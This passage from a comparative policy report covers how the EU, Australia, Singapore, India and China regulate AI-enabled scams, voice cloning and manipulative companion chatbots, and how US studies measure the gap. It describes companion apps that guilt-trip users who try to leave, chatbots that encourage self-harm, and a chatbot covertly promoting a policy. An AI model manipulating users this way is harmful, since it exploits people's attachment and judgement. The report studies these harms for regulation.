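The guidelines don't lower the threshold of significant harm, and no guidance could remove it from the statute. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

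Boine's definition would clearly cover the companion app, which uses a user's attachment to discourage them from leaving. It is less clear whether it would cover the bookselling chatbot that Salvi and colleagues tested, because most people who chose a promoted book were content to keep it. Without a harm threshold, the definition would also revive the free-speech objection to officials judging political messages. It might be better to keep the threshold for political messages and lower it for commercial products, where officials already make such judgements under consumer law.

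### Who enforces what

| Authority | Law | What it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | AI Act, rules on models | Developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| AI Office | AI Act, rules on products, including Article 5 | Products that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest platforms | 7% or €35 million |
| National market surveillance authorities | The same rules on products | Most other AI products and their users | 7% or €35 million |
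| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | 6% |
| National consumer authorities | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders who mislead or pressure consumers | Varies, but at least 4% in large cross-border cases |

The Act usually caps fines at the higher of the two figures, but for small firms it uses the lower. If the voice-cloning company had 100,000 customers paying €5 a month, its revenue would be €6 million a year and its maximum fine for a banned practice would be €420,000, while its criminal customers take £208 million a year. An order to withdraw the service from the market would be a much stronger threat.

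The second row of the table is largely a result of the omnibus, which took effect in late July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Before that, the Commission's guidelines described national authorities as the enforcers of Article 5. Now the AI Office alone supervises a product if the same company, or another in its group, developed both the product and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI built into the largest platforms. Exceptions include some systems used by the police and by financial institutions.

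The EU does not have the gap that Ofcom encountered in Britain with Grok. The AI Office supervises both the standalone service and the version inside X, and the Commission can use the Digital Services Act (DSA) against X itself. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA case into how X had handled the risks of adding Grok to its network.

The change also makes a companion app's regulator depend on who made the underlying model. The AI Office is responsible for an app that runs on its maker's own general-purpose model, while an identical app that runs on a model rented from another company falls to a national authority. A start-up could therefore change its regulator by switching models. Users see the same guilt trip in either case and probably don't know which model is behind it.

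Under the omnibus, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying that it intends to act or explaining why it won't, and must then report on major developments. No such duty applies to the British or American testers' findings. Anyone, including users of companion apps, can also complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but a complaint does not guarantee an investigation.

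### Where a case can still be lost

Restrictions on the use of information can hinder a case even when it is clear which regulator is responsible. The AI Office may use what it collects in an investigation of a company's products only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to the omnibus's preamble, information gathered under either the AI Act or the DSA can be used under the other only if the company agrees.

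If the Commission's DSA staff obtain an internal study showing that guilt-tripping farewell messages keep teenagers online for an extra 20 minutes, they can ask the AI Office for its opinion on whether Article 5 of the AI Act applies. But if the company refuses to let the AI Office use the study, the AI Office has to demand the evidence again under its own powers. This is slower than sharing the study, but less damaging than the confidentiality clause in the US bill H.R. 9363, because the AI Office can at least compel the company to answer.

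The amended Act gives bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies, a right to documents held by market surveillance authorities. It doesn't clearly give consumer authorities the same right, though they keep any powers they already have to question the company directly.

National institutions can reduce the problem by holding several roles. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for example, regulates phone networks and coordinates the country's enforcement of the DSA. It also publishes guidance on AI, including *Prohibited practices*, which sets out the same four conditions as the Commission. One agency could therefore see both the fraudulent call and the platform that carried the advert, although the bank would still answer to a different supervisor.

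The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, so a national court or parliament would have to deal with an intelligence service that used a chatbot to influence the public. The Act still covers police use, as the guidelines make clear.

The exclusion is harder to apply to foreign propaganda. A hostile government might argue that its own influence system serves national security, and the AI Office could hardly fine a foreign intelligence service. The AI Office could still question a commercial developer whose chatbot the foreign service used, since a product sold to the public is not exclusively for national security. But a national intelligence service would often be the first to detect such an operation, and it has no general duty to tell the AI Office.

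### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, is the source of much of Britain's consumer law. Like that law, it focuses on decisions about products, so it largely does not cover a chatbot's guilt trip that only prolongs a free conversation.

The DSA separately bans platform designs that deceive or manipulate users. The ban exempts practices that the directive or data-protection law already covers, and it applies only to online platforms. A companion app that gives users no way to publish anything probably isn't an online platform. A manipulative design in such an app could therefore fall outside both laws if it isn't commercial enough for the directive to cover.

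On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would address this. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. Article 10 would ban traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The Commission could add to a list of designs that are always unfair, and could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

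The new ban would have no threshold of significant harm, so it could cover the companion app much more easily than Article 5 can. But the app's makers would argue that the word "otherwise" means that manipulation, too, must affect economic behaviour. They might also argue that a sentence in a chat isn't part of an interface's design. A court might well reject both arguments, but lawmakers could settle them more simply by adding "guilt-based farewell messages" to the list of banned designs.

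The proposal would also widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance. Someone who turns to a companion app after a bereavement could qualify. The Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog, the proposed article on personalised adverts leaves this out. The article protects only minors and people targeted through sensitive data, such as health information.

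*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the proposal's ideas but questions its scope and coherence. It also leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. Consumers are harder to protect when an agent shops for them, because a seller could manipulate the agent without showing the user an interface.

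Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal. After they adopt it, companies would have 12 months to comply. Whatever its final form, the proposal would do little for the other two cases, because a political campaign isn't a trader and the victim of a cloned voice never used the cloning service's interface.

### Payment rules and the platforms' share

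The EU's planned payment rules are the only rules discussed here that would make platforms pay for fraud losses. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on them in November 2025. The agreement gives firms more than a year to prepare after formal adoption, so the rules did not protect anyone defrauded in 2026.

Under the agreement, a bank must refund a customer who approved a payment because a fraudster posed as the bank, as long as the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks must also cover losses if they fail to use proper fraud prevention. An online platform must compensate banks for refunds if it knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. Firms that advertise financial services will have to show the largest platforms and search engines that they may legally offer those services.

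Suppose a fake bank advert runs for ten days and defrauds ten people a day of €500 each. A bank reports it to the platform at the end of the fourth day, but the platform leaves it up. The banks refund all 100 victims. They can recover the €30,000 lost in the last six days from the platform, but they bear the €20,000 lost in the first four. The platform now has a reason to act quickly on reports, but little new reason to look for fraud before anyone complains.

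The result changes if the advert is a deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment. Because the fraudster isn't posing as a bank, the banks owe refunds only if their own fraud prevention was inadequate. If the banks refund nobody, the platform owes nothing, even if it ignored repeated warnings. The retired engineer in Surrey would have a weaker claim under these rules than under Britain's, though Britain's rules require nothing of the platform.

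A call from a fake grandson also falls outside the bank-impersonation rule, and no platform carried an advert. The company that cloned the grandson's voice doesn't contribute under either system. In the EU, the best available case against that company is still one under Article 5, brought by whichever national authority is responsible for a small firm that built its service on someone else's model.

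## Australia, Singapore, India and China

Australia has passed a law that will require banks, phone companies and platforms to look for scams themselves, which goes further than the EU's planned payment rules. Singapore's police can already order platforms to act against scams. India relies mainly on general consumer law. In China, one regulator leads on online content, chatbots and data security.

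### Australia

The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 lets the Australian government designate industries whose firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and must respond to customers who complain. Courts can impose fines of more than A$50 million for the most serious breaches. The first designation took effect on 23 May 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). It covers banking, telecoms and what the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026) calls "key digital platforms".

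The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* reports that Australia's November 2025 draft excluded dating apps and online marketplaces. Cryptocurrency exchanges and AI suppliers are also outside the first three industries. The government can add industries without a new Act, so it could in principle include voice-cloning services.

The consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), oversees Australia's scams framework and the platforms. The government has assigned banks to the financial regulator, ASIC, and phone companies to the communications regulator, ACMA. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* names the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service, as the single place to complain about all three industries. Victims won't have to work out first which one let them down.

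If the retired engineer in Surrey lost his £20,000 in Australia after the duties begin, he could claim against both his bank and Facebook, assuming Facebook counts as a key platform. But, unlike in Britain, he would have to show that one of them had failed in its duties.

The Australian government also wants victims with verified losses below A$3,000 to receive automatic refunds, partly to save the cost of investigating small claims. Every victim of the hypothetical voice-cloning company would qualify, since each lost £400. Regulators usually give cases with small losses lower priority, but under this proposal those victims would get refunds sooner. Victims who lost A$3,000 or more would still have to wait for an investigation.

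Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, and AFCA will start hearing scam complaints that month (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*), so the framework has no results yet. Reported losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, so any later fall will be hard to credit to the Act alone. Under older rules, phone companies blocked 109.9 million scam calls and 41.1 million scam texts in the last three months of 2025, but nobody knows how many would have cost someone money.

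Australia has no comparable law on manipulation. In October 2025 the Australian Treasury (2025) concluded that AI did not require specific changes to the ACCC's powers. Nine months later, in the Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers promised to examine consumer-law options for AI shopping agents and for "surveillance pricing", which uses data about customers to set what they pay. They also promised a law imposing a "digital duty of care" on AI companies, which could cover a companion app that guilt-trips users who try to leave, even if they never buy anything. But Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, notes that the government first committed to the duty in late 2024, and that it dropped a separate plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI with almost no explanation.

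Australia's new AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, advises the ACCC and other regulators. The institute's *About us* page lists supporting regulators as one of its three goals and includes consumer protection among the relevant laws. The American testing centre has no such instruction to help the FTC. The Australian institute has also taken part in international tests of AI agents that covered fraud. But the department's *Keep Australians safe* leaves regulators responsible for harms in their own fields. The institute can tell the ACCC that a product is unsafe, and the ACCC decides whether to open a case.

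Fraser considers the institute's budget of A$29.9 million over four years far too small and wants it to have stronger powers. The budget is about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a quarter of what the bill H.R. 9363 would authorise for the institute's American counterpart. The criticism is persuasive for testing the most advanced models, but checking whether a handful of voice-cloning services ask for proof of consent would cost very little. If a service had misled its customers, the ACCC could use the results under existing law.

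### Singapore

Singapore treats fraud mainly as a police matter, and its police have powers that regulators hold in other countries. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, officials can order an online service to remove or block content linked to crime. The threshold for an order is lower for scams than for other offences because scams "unfold with great speed and skill". The minister Josephine Teo used those words in Petir's *Can we create a safer online space?* (2023), an article on the ruling party's website.

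The Act also lets officials set rules in advance for designated services. *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026) lists WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Apple, Google, Carousell (an online marketplace), Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. New codes issued in August 2026 require social networks to promptly take down adverts they have reason to suspect are scams. Designated services must also check that anyone advertising financial services holds a licence. A platform that ran the Martin Lewis deepfake without checking the advertiser would break the code, even if no user had complained.

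Until this year, a platform in Singapore that ignored an order to comply faced a court fine of up to S$1 million. In September, Goh, a minister of state for home affairs, took a bill through Parliament that lets officials impose penalties of up to S$10 million themselves. Goh called this the highest fixed financial penalty in Singapore's law, but Meta took in that much revenue in less than half an hour, on average, in 2024. Officials may count each failure separately, so repeated breaches could cost more.

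The Protection from Scams Act 2025 gives the police power over victims' own bank accounts. When someone insists on sending money to a fraudster, officers can order banks to restrict that person's transfers. They must first have considered other steps, such as involving relatives or social workers, as Fintech News Singapore explains. The police issued only 18 of these orders in the Act's first year. The September bill adds three orders aimed at the accounts and people that fraudsters rely on:

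- An account disabling order suspends an account for up to 30 days, renewable once, if the police suspect that someone will use it for a scam.
- A disclosure order makes a company hand over information about an account.
- A service limitation order restricts a suspected or proven scam helper's access to services, such as online banking, for up to three years.

The police want to use these orders to trace networks. In a trial, they gave banks the details of suspicious accounts, and the banks found an average of one more unreported account for each one they were given. Sharing details this way overcomes a common obstacle, which is that the bank, the phone company and the police each hold only part of the evidence.

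CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of Parliament raised the harm to innocent account holders during the debate, and that one of them suggested an appeal channel outside the police. Appeals against the new orders go to the Commissioner of Police, who can delegate them to a senior officer. Goh replied that the police had blocked more than 70,000 websites in 2026 and received six requests to reconsider. So few requests are weak evidence that the blocks were accurate, because the owner of a foreign site may never notice that Singapore has blocked it. They are also a poor guide to bank accounts, whose owners notice a block at once.

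Singapore's loss-sharing rules, in force since December 2024, are much narrower than Britain's refund scheme. They cover phishing, in which a fraudster steals someone's login details and makes payments without permission. A bank that failed in any of its anti-scam duties pays the whole loss, according to a ministerial answer in the Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government's Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023). If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in its own, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

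Most victims get nothing from these rules because they made the transfer themselves, as happened in 80.8% of reported scams in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Phishing accounted for only S$9.6 million of the S$410.6 million lost, or 2.3%. Gan (2026), who chairs the central bank, defends the banks in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* on the ground that even sophisticated software struggles to tell a transfer induced by deception from an ordinary one. That explains why banks miss these frauds, but it doesn't justify making victims bear the whole loss.

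The police figures for the first half of each year allow a comparison before and after the main measures:

| First half of | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) | New measures in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | 342.1 | None of those described here |
| 2023 | 22,853 | 309.4 | None of those described here |
| 2024 | 26,563 | 522.4 | Online Criminal Harms Act from February, first codes from June |
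| 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 | Loss-sharing rules |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 | Protection from Scams Act |

Scam cases in Singapore were 37% lower in 2026 than at the 2024 peak, and losses were 21% lower. Compared with 2023, the last year before the Online Criminal Harms Act took effect, cases were 26% lower but losses were 33% higher. For full years, cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$913.1 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026).

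Some evidence suggests the measures helped. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, cases that began on Facebook fell by 35.9% and those that began with a phone call fell by 49.1%. Goh cites a UN estimate that scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so Singapore was not simply following a regional trend. But cases on Carousell rose by 17.1%, although it is a designated service. Losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or a boss, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. Singapore also limited SIM cards, added bank checks and introduced caning for scam offences during this period, so the totals cannot show how much each measure contributed.

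Singapore has done less about manipulation by companies. Its transparency guidelines for chatbots are voluntary, as noted in a question to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). Ministers have strong powers over political content, including powers to order corrections of false statements and to act against foreign interference, but neither covers a companion app that plays on its user's guilt. Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based at a university and has no enforcement powers. Voice-cloning services are not among the designated services. The police might be able to make one disable its criminal customers' accounts, but only if it counts as a service provider under the amended Act.

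### India

In India, where the Kolkata victim lives, fraud and consumer law are almost separate systems. The police handle fraud, supported by the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. Reported losses to cyber fraud roughly tripled, from about 75 billion rupees in 2023 to about 228 billion in 2024. The Central Consumer Protection Authority (CCPA) enforces consumer law, and tribunals called consumer forums hear individual claims.

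*AI and Consumer Rights in India* finds that the Consumer Protection Act 2019 can cover most of the companies behind an AI product. A model developer or a data supplier could count as a manufacturer, a firm that adapts the model as a seller, and a firm that runs a chatbot as a service provider. If a chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, the customer could complain of deficient service.

The Act's exclusions matter more for persuasion and fraud than the paper's broadly favourable assessment suggests. The Act doesn't cover free services, so it may not cover a free companion app. In a product-liability claim, emotional distress counts only when it accompanies physical injury, illness or damage to property, and purely economic loss doesn't appear to count. So even if the man in Kolkata had been a paying customer of the cloning service, he might not have been able to recover his 95,990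 rupees through such a claim.

If a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm, the family also has to show that its answers led to the injury. The paper cites a 2026 California jury verdict that Meta and Google had harmed a young woman by designing addictive platforms, which suggests that claimants could challenge a product's design instead of a single answer. But it cautions that Indian law focuses more on contracts and whether a product performs as promised.

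India has a rule that nearly covers the companion app's farewell messages. The CCPA's 2023 guidelines on "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure users) prohibit "confirm shaming" (using fear, shame or guilt to push someone into buying something or keeping a subscription). Like British consumer law, the guidelines would probably apply only if the guilt kept a user paying. The CCPA can enforce consumer law against manipulative design, and in June 2026 it acted against Physics Wallah, an online education company, over misleading adverts and default settings.

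People in India often go to court to protect their "personality rights", meaning control over their name, image or voice. Most are celebrities, who can afford lawyers and have a valuable identity to defend. In principle the real Ajoy could also object to the copying of his voice, but he lost no money and may never learn who copied it.

The paper proposes that India's AI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions without regulatory powers, should train the consumer forums, and that the CCPA should teach the public about AI. Training could help a forum decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice came from a design choice or from a user's unusual request. It would link the two kinds of body directly and cost less than giving every forum its own engineers. It would not help with claims that the Act excludes, or help fraud victims who were never customers.

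### China

China comes closest to an undivided mandate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees online content and data security and has a leading role in rules on AI, but it shares some of the work. In April 2026 it issued rules on human-like chatbots jointly with the planning and industry authorities, the police ministry and the market regulator, which is the country's main consumer regulator, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Because they issued the rules together, none of them can easily dismiss a manipulative companion chatbot as outside its field.

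The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft banned emotional manipulation and required companion services to let users leave without obstruction and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The guilt-tripping companion would have directly broken the draft whether or not the user was paying, with no need to prove significant harm. According to Latham & Watkins, separate rules from March 2026 require expert ethical review for some high-risk AI work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

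China also regulates voice-cloning suppliers. Under 2023 rules on AI-made media, a service must verify its users' real identities and prompt them to get the consent of anyone whose voice they copy. The identity check matters more, because a tick box might satisfy the consent duty. The invented company's 500 criminal customers would have had to register under real or stolen identities, which would give the police records to investigate. A 2022 law against telecom and online fraud puts further duties on banks, phone companies and internet firms.

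China's controls on models are stricter than any that a security institute elsewhere can impose. A company needs the state's permission to offer the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion, which means passing a security assessment and registering. The British institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

The drawback of China's approach is that its rules can also restrict political speech. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values". The draft rules on human-like chatbots barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, along with obscenity, gambling, violence and defamation, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Democracies also restrict some of this content, but in China "national security" can cover criticism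 of the government. The officials who interpret the term answer to the party being criticised, and courts provide little independent check.

That makes the protections hard to separate from surveillance. To detect dependence, a companion service has to monitor intimate conversations, which can also reveal a user's political or religious views. Identity checks catch fraudsters but also remove everyone else's anonymity. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), in the state-run Economic Information Daily, describes protecting national security and individuals' rights as aims of the same rules. When those aims conflict, users have no independent consumer regulator to take their side.

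A mandate of this kind also misses persuasion by the state, which is the largest persuader in China and which its own regulator has no reason to restrain. The effects may reach other countries through Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, as the American tests suggested. China's protections may not apply to users there. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft rules did not cover products aimed at overseas users, so a British user of a Chinese companion app could not have relied on them.

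The chatbot rules are too recent to have measurable results. Chinese police reported solving 437,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2023 and 294,000 in 2024. These counts don't show whether fraud fell or police solved a smaller share of it.

### The four compared

| | Australia | Singapore | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | ACCC, with ASIC for banks and ACMA for phone companies | Police, with the central bank and the communications regulator | Police and the Cyber Crime Coordination Centre | Police, with duties on banks, phone companies and internet firms |
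| Manipulation | ACCC where trade is involved, with a wider duty of care planned | Voluntary chatbot guidelines, and separate laws on political content | CCPA where it affects a purchase | CAC and four other authorities |
| Advanced models | Advisory institute in a ministry | Advisory institute at a university | Advisory research network | CAC, before public release |
| Main powers | Large fines and a single complaints service, from March 2027 | Police orders to platforms and banks | Orders against traders and compensation claims | Identity checks, content rules and control over release |
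| Recorded results | None yet from the framework | Scam losses down 21% between the first halves of 2024 and 2026 | Reported cyber-fraud losses tripled in 2024, and no AI consumer cases | Counts of solved fraud cases, and none yet from the chatbot rules |

Singapore's approach depends partly on its size. It has one police force and a few large banks, some of which have had staff working alongside officers in its Anti-Scam Centre since 2019. The police receive about 90 scam reports a day. At the same rate per person, India would receive more than 20,000 a day, spread across many state police forces and a much larger banking system. India could copy the automatic sharing of account details more easily than officers' conversations with individual victims.

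Singapore's political system also matters, because one party has governed since independence and can usually pass the laws it wants. Platforms can appeal against the new penalties only to a minister, whose decision is final, and the police hear appeals against their own account orders. A country with stronger constitutional courts could adopt the same powers but would probably need an independent appeal body. Few democracies would accept caning, and scam cases began to fall a year before Singapore introduced it for scams.

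The Australian design relies less on either factor, since sector duties and a single complaints service could work in a large federation or a small state. It needs capable regulators, though, and a dispute service that can handle many claims. India could quickly write similar duties into law, but the shortage of technical staff that already holds back its consumer forums would also hinder enforcement.

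Approval before release and compulsory identity checks fit a state that already controls publishing, but in the United States they would face serious free-speech challenges. The duty to let users leave an AI companion does not depend on that control, so a democracy could adopt it without the rest.

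## How large the gap is: document counts, expert ratings and incident records

A list of powers shows which regulators could act on a harm, but not how much attention officials give it or how often it happens. In the United States, researchers have tried to measure both by counting government documents, asking experts for ratings and collecting incident reports.

### Counting documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published in September 2026, analysed 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and executive orders. The documents came from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A score of 1 meant no mention,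 2 meant a few sentences at most, and 3 meant a clear description of specific measures.

The researchers used these scores to calculate:

- Breadth = documents that mention a risk ÷ all 684 documents
- Depth = documents that score 3 on the risk ÷ documents that mention it
- Sector share = documents that mention both the risk and a given sector ÷ documents that mention the risk
- Attention divergence = (experts' vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share

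The rating comes from a separate survey and runs from 1 to 5, so the last formula rescales it to between 0 and 1. For example, 160 documents mention "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which gives a breadth of 160 ÷ 684, or 23.4%. Of those documents, 62 score 3, for a depth of 38.8%. Experts gave finance the top rating of 5 for vulnerability to fraud, which rescales to 1, but only 20% of the 160 documents mention finance. The attention divergence is therefore 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, close to the maximum of 1.

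| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 38.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 25.0% |

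Fraud ranks seventh of the 24 risks in federal documents, ahead of cyberattacks and weapons, and receives a similar level of detail, so on these figures it is not neglected. Loss of human agency, the risk closest to the harm that manipulation does to a person's ability to decide, gets much less attention. Only 16 documents cover it in detail.

The study has no separate category for persuasion. It groups political influence with disinformation and surveillance, the manipulation of individuals with fraud, and a model's persuasive ability with other dangerous capabilities. It counts dependence on a companion app as overreliance. The study therefore can't show how many documents deal with persuasion without deception.

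The fraud count may also be wrong. In an appendix, the descriptions of two risks, fraud and "cyberattacks and weapons", each appear under the other's label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the list of risks, numbers fraud 4.3 on its website, but the study gives that number to cyberattacks and weapons. The two sets of figures could therefore be swapped. If so, fraud appears in 112 documents, with a depth of 42.9%, and the 20% share for finance might belong to cyberattacks and weapons. Fraud would then rank tenth, still ahead of most risks.

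If the labels are correct, the mismatch is in the sectors the fraud documents cover. In every broad group of risks, more than half of the documents cover public administration and under 30% cover finance. Banks handle the payment in most frauds, so a document that omits them misses one of the best places to stop the money.

A divergence of 0.80 overstates the mismatch. For a sector with the top rating, the score reaches zero only if every fraud document mentions that sector. The fraud category also covers plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, and a bill about either has no reason to mention banks. The fraud documents mention finance more often than the full set does, where it appears in 93 of 684 documents (13.6%). The researchers describe the scores as a relative ranking of sectors, not a measure of any gap's size.

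The study's counts have other limitations. A bill that never passed counts as much as an enacted law. Omitting general laws such as Section 5 matters particularly for finance, which is already heavily regulated. A document can also describe in detail a measure that no one enforces.

The machine scoring adds more uncertainty. According to CSET, the project team began by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the models tended to count a document as covering a risk when it only contained language about governance. That would inflate the counts, including the one for fraud, so the risks may get less attention than the table suggests.

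### What the experts rated

The vulnerability ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts carried out in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, saw one another's answers and could then revise their own. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the data or analysis.

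The top rating for finance is not specific to fraud, because finance received a median of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. These high ratings raise its divergence score for almost every risk and help explain why finance has the largest gap of any sector between vulnerability and breadth of coverage. The ratings also don't measure how well existing law protects a sector.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons, which security institutes put first, were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, but disinformation and influence were close behind at 22.1%. Overreliance came eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth when they rated severity.

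One possible reason is that the severity scale suits sudden disasters better than slow harms. Its top level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Many small losses can reach that level only if they are added together. The FTC's upper estimate of older Americans' fraud losses in 2025 is above $100 billion, though it includes scams that did not use AI.

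### Incident records

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) assigned each of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 to one type of harm. Scams and consumer fraud were the largest group, with 22 incidents, followed by political misinformation and influence operations, with 16. The 148 incidents added from May to July included 27 scams and 25 influence operations. Over the six months, scams made up 19% of new entries and influence operations 16%.

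Those shares depend heavily on where the database's researchers look. Atherton searched Kosovo's news for incidents that the foreign press had missed, and that news supplied 14 of the 25 influence operations added from May to July. Without those 14, influence operations fall from 17% of that period's entries to 8%.

Fraud's share is higher in other counts from the same database. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews linked 132 of 346 incidents in 2025 (38%) to fraud. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 329 of the 426 incidents caused by malicious actors as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Different definitions of fraud probably explain much of the variation, but fraud is a large category in every count.

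The tracker's language model also estimated how many incidents would fall under the EU AI Act's bans. The MIT AI Risk Initiative currently puts the share at 5%. That looks low for a database with so many deepfake scams, since the ban on manipulative and deceptive AI probably covers scams that cause large losses. The model may have classified most scams as ordinary crime.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded AI incidents rose between 2022 and 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 figure by October. This does not prove that AI is becoming more harmful. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a rise could mean that people report incidents more readily, that more people use AI, or that each use has become more dangerous.

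Journalists can easily mistake such counts for measurements. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The database's February roundup, an informal blog post, stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline called the post a "study" that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

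Abraham and colleagues contrast the data available on fraud with the data on self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California have to report collisions, and the state also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. Nobody has to report cloned-voice calls or the number of voices that software has cloned. To estimate how widely people use deepfake tools, they used the popularity of eight free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The popularity of free programs is weak evidence about criminals who pay for a commercial service.

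A single entry can also cover many victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some described a single person and others the users of a whole service. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of a few broad estimates.

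The database also misses most ordinary fraud. It had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026, and customers of the hypothetical voice-cloning company would defraud that many people in little more than a day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, suggests that coverage may get worse because journalists lose interest in incidents that become routine.

Slow harms are even less visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone could report. Most of the influence operations in Atherton's lists involve fake images, videos or accounts, which a journalist can find and describe. A chatbot that quietly promoted one policy for eight weeks, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, would probably never appear there.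 The records are reasonable evidence that AI-assisted fraud is common, but they provide almost no evidence of how common covert persuasion is.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new AI rules argue that consumer law already covers the worst harms. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) examined this claim in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, published in Lawfare. They concluded that American law on housing, employment, insurance, lending and the information people receive covers AI "at least partially", with some ambiguities and gaps.

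The best argument for relying on existing law is that most of it prohibits conduct regardless of the tool used. Lenders have to explain why they refused someone credit, for example, and in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that using AI did not exempt them. The states' cases against OpenAI suggest that general consumer law can apply to a chatbot's design as well as its adverts.

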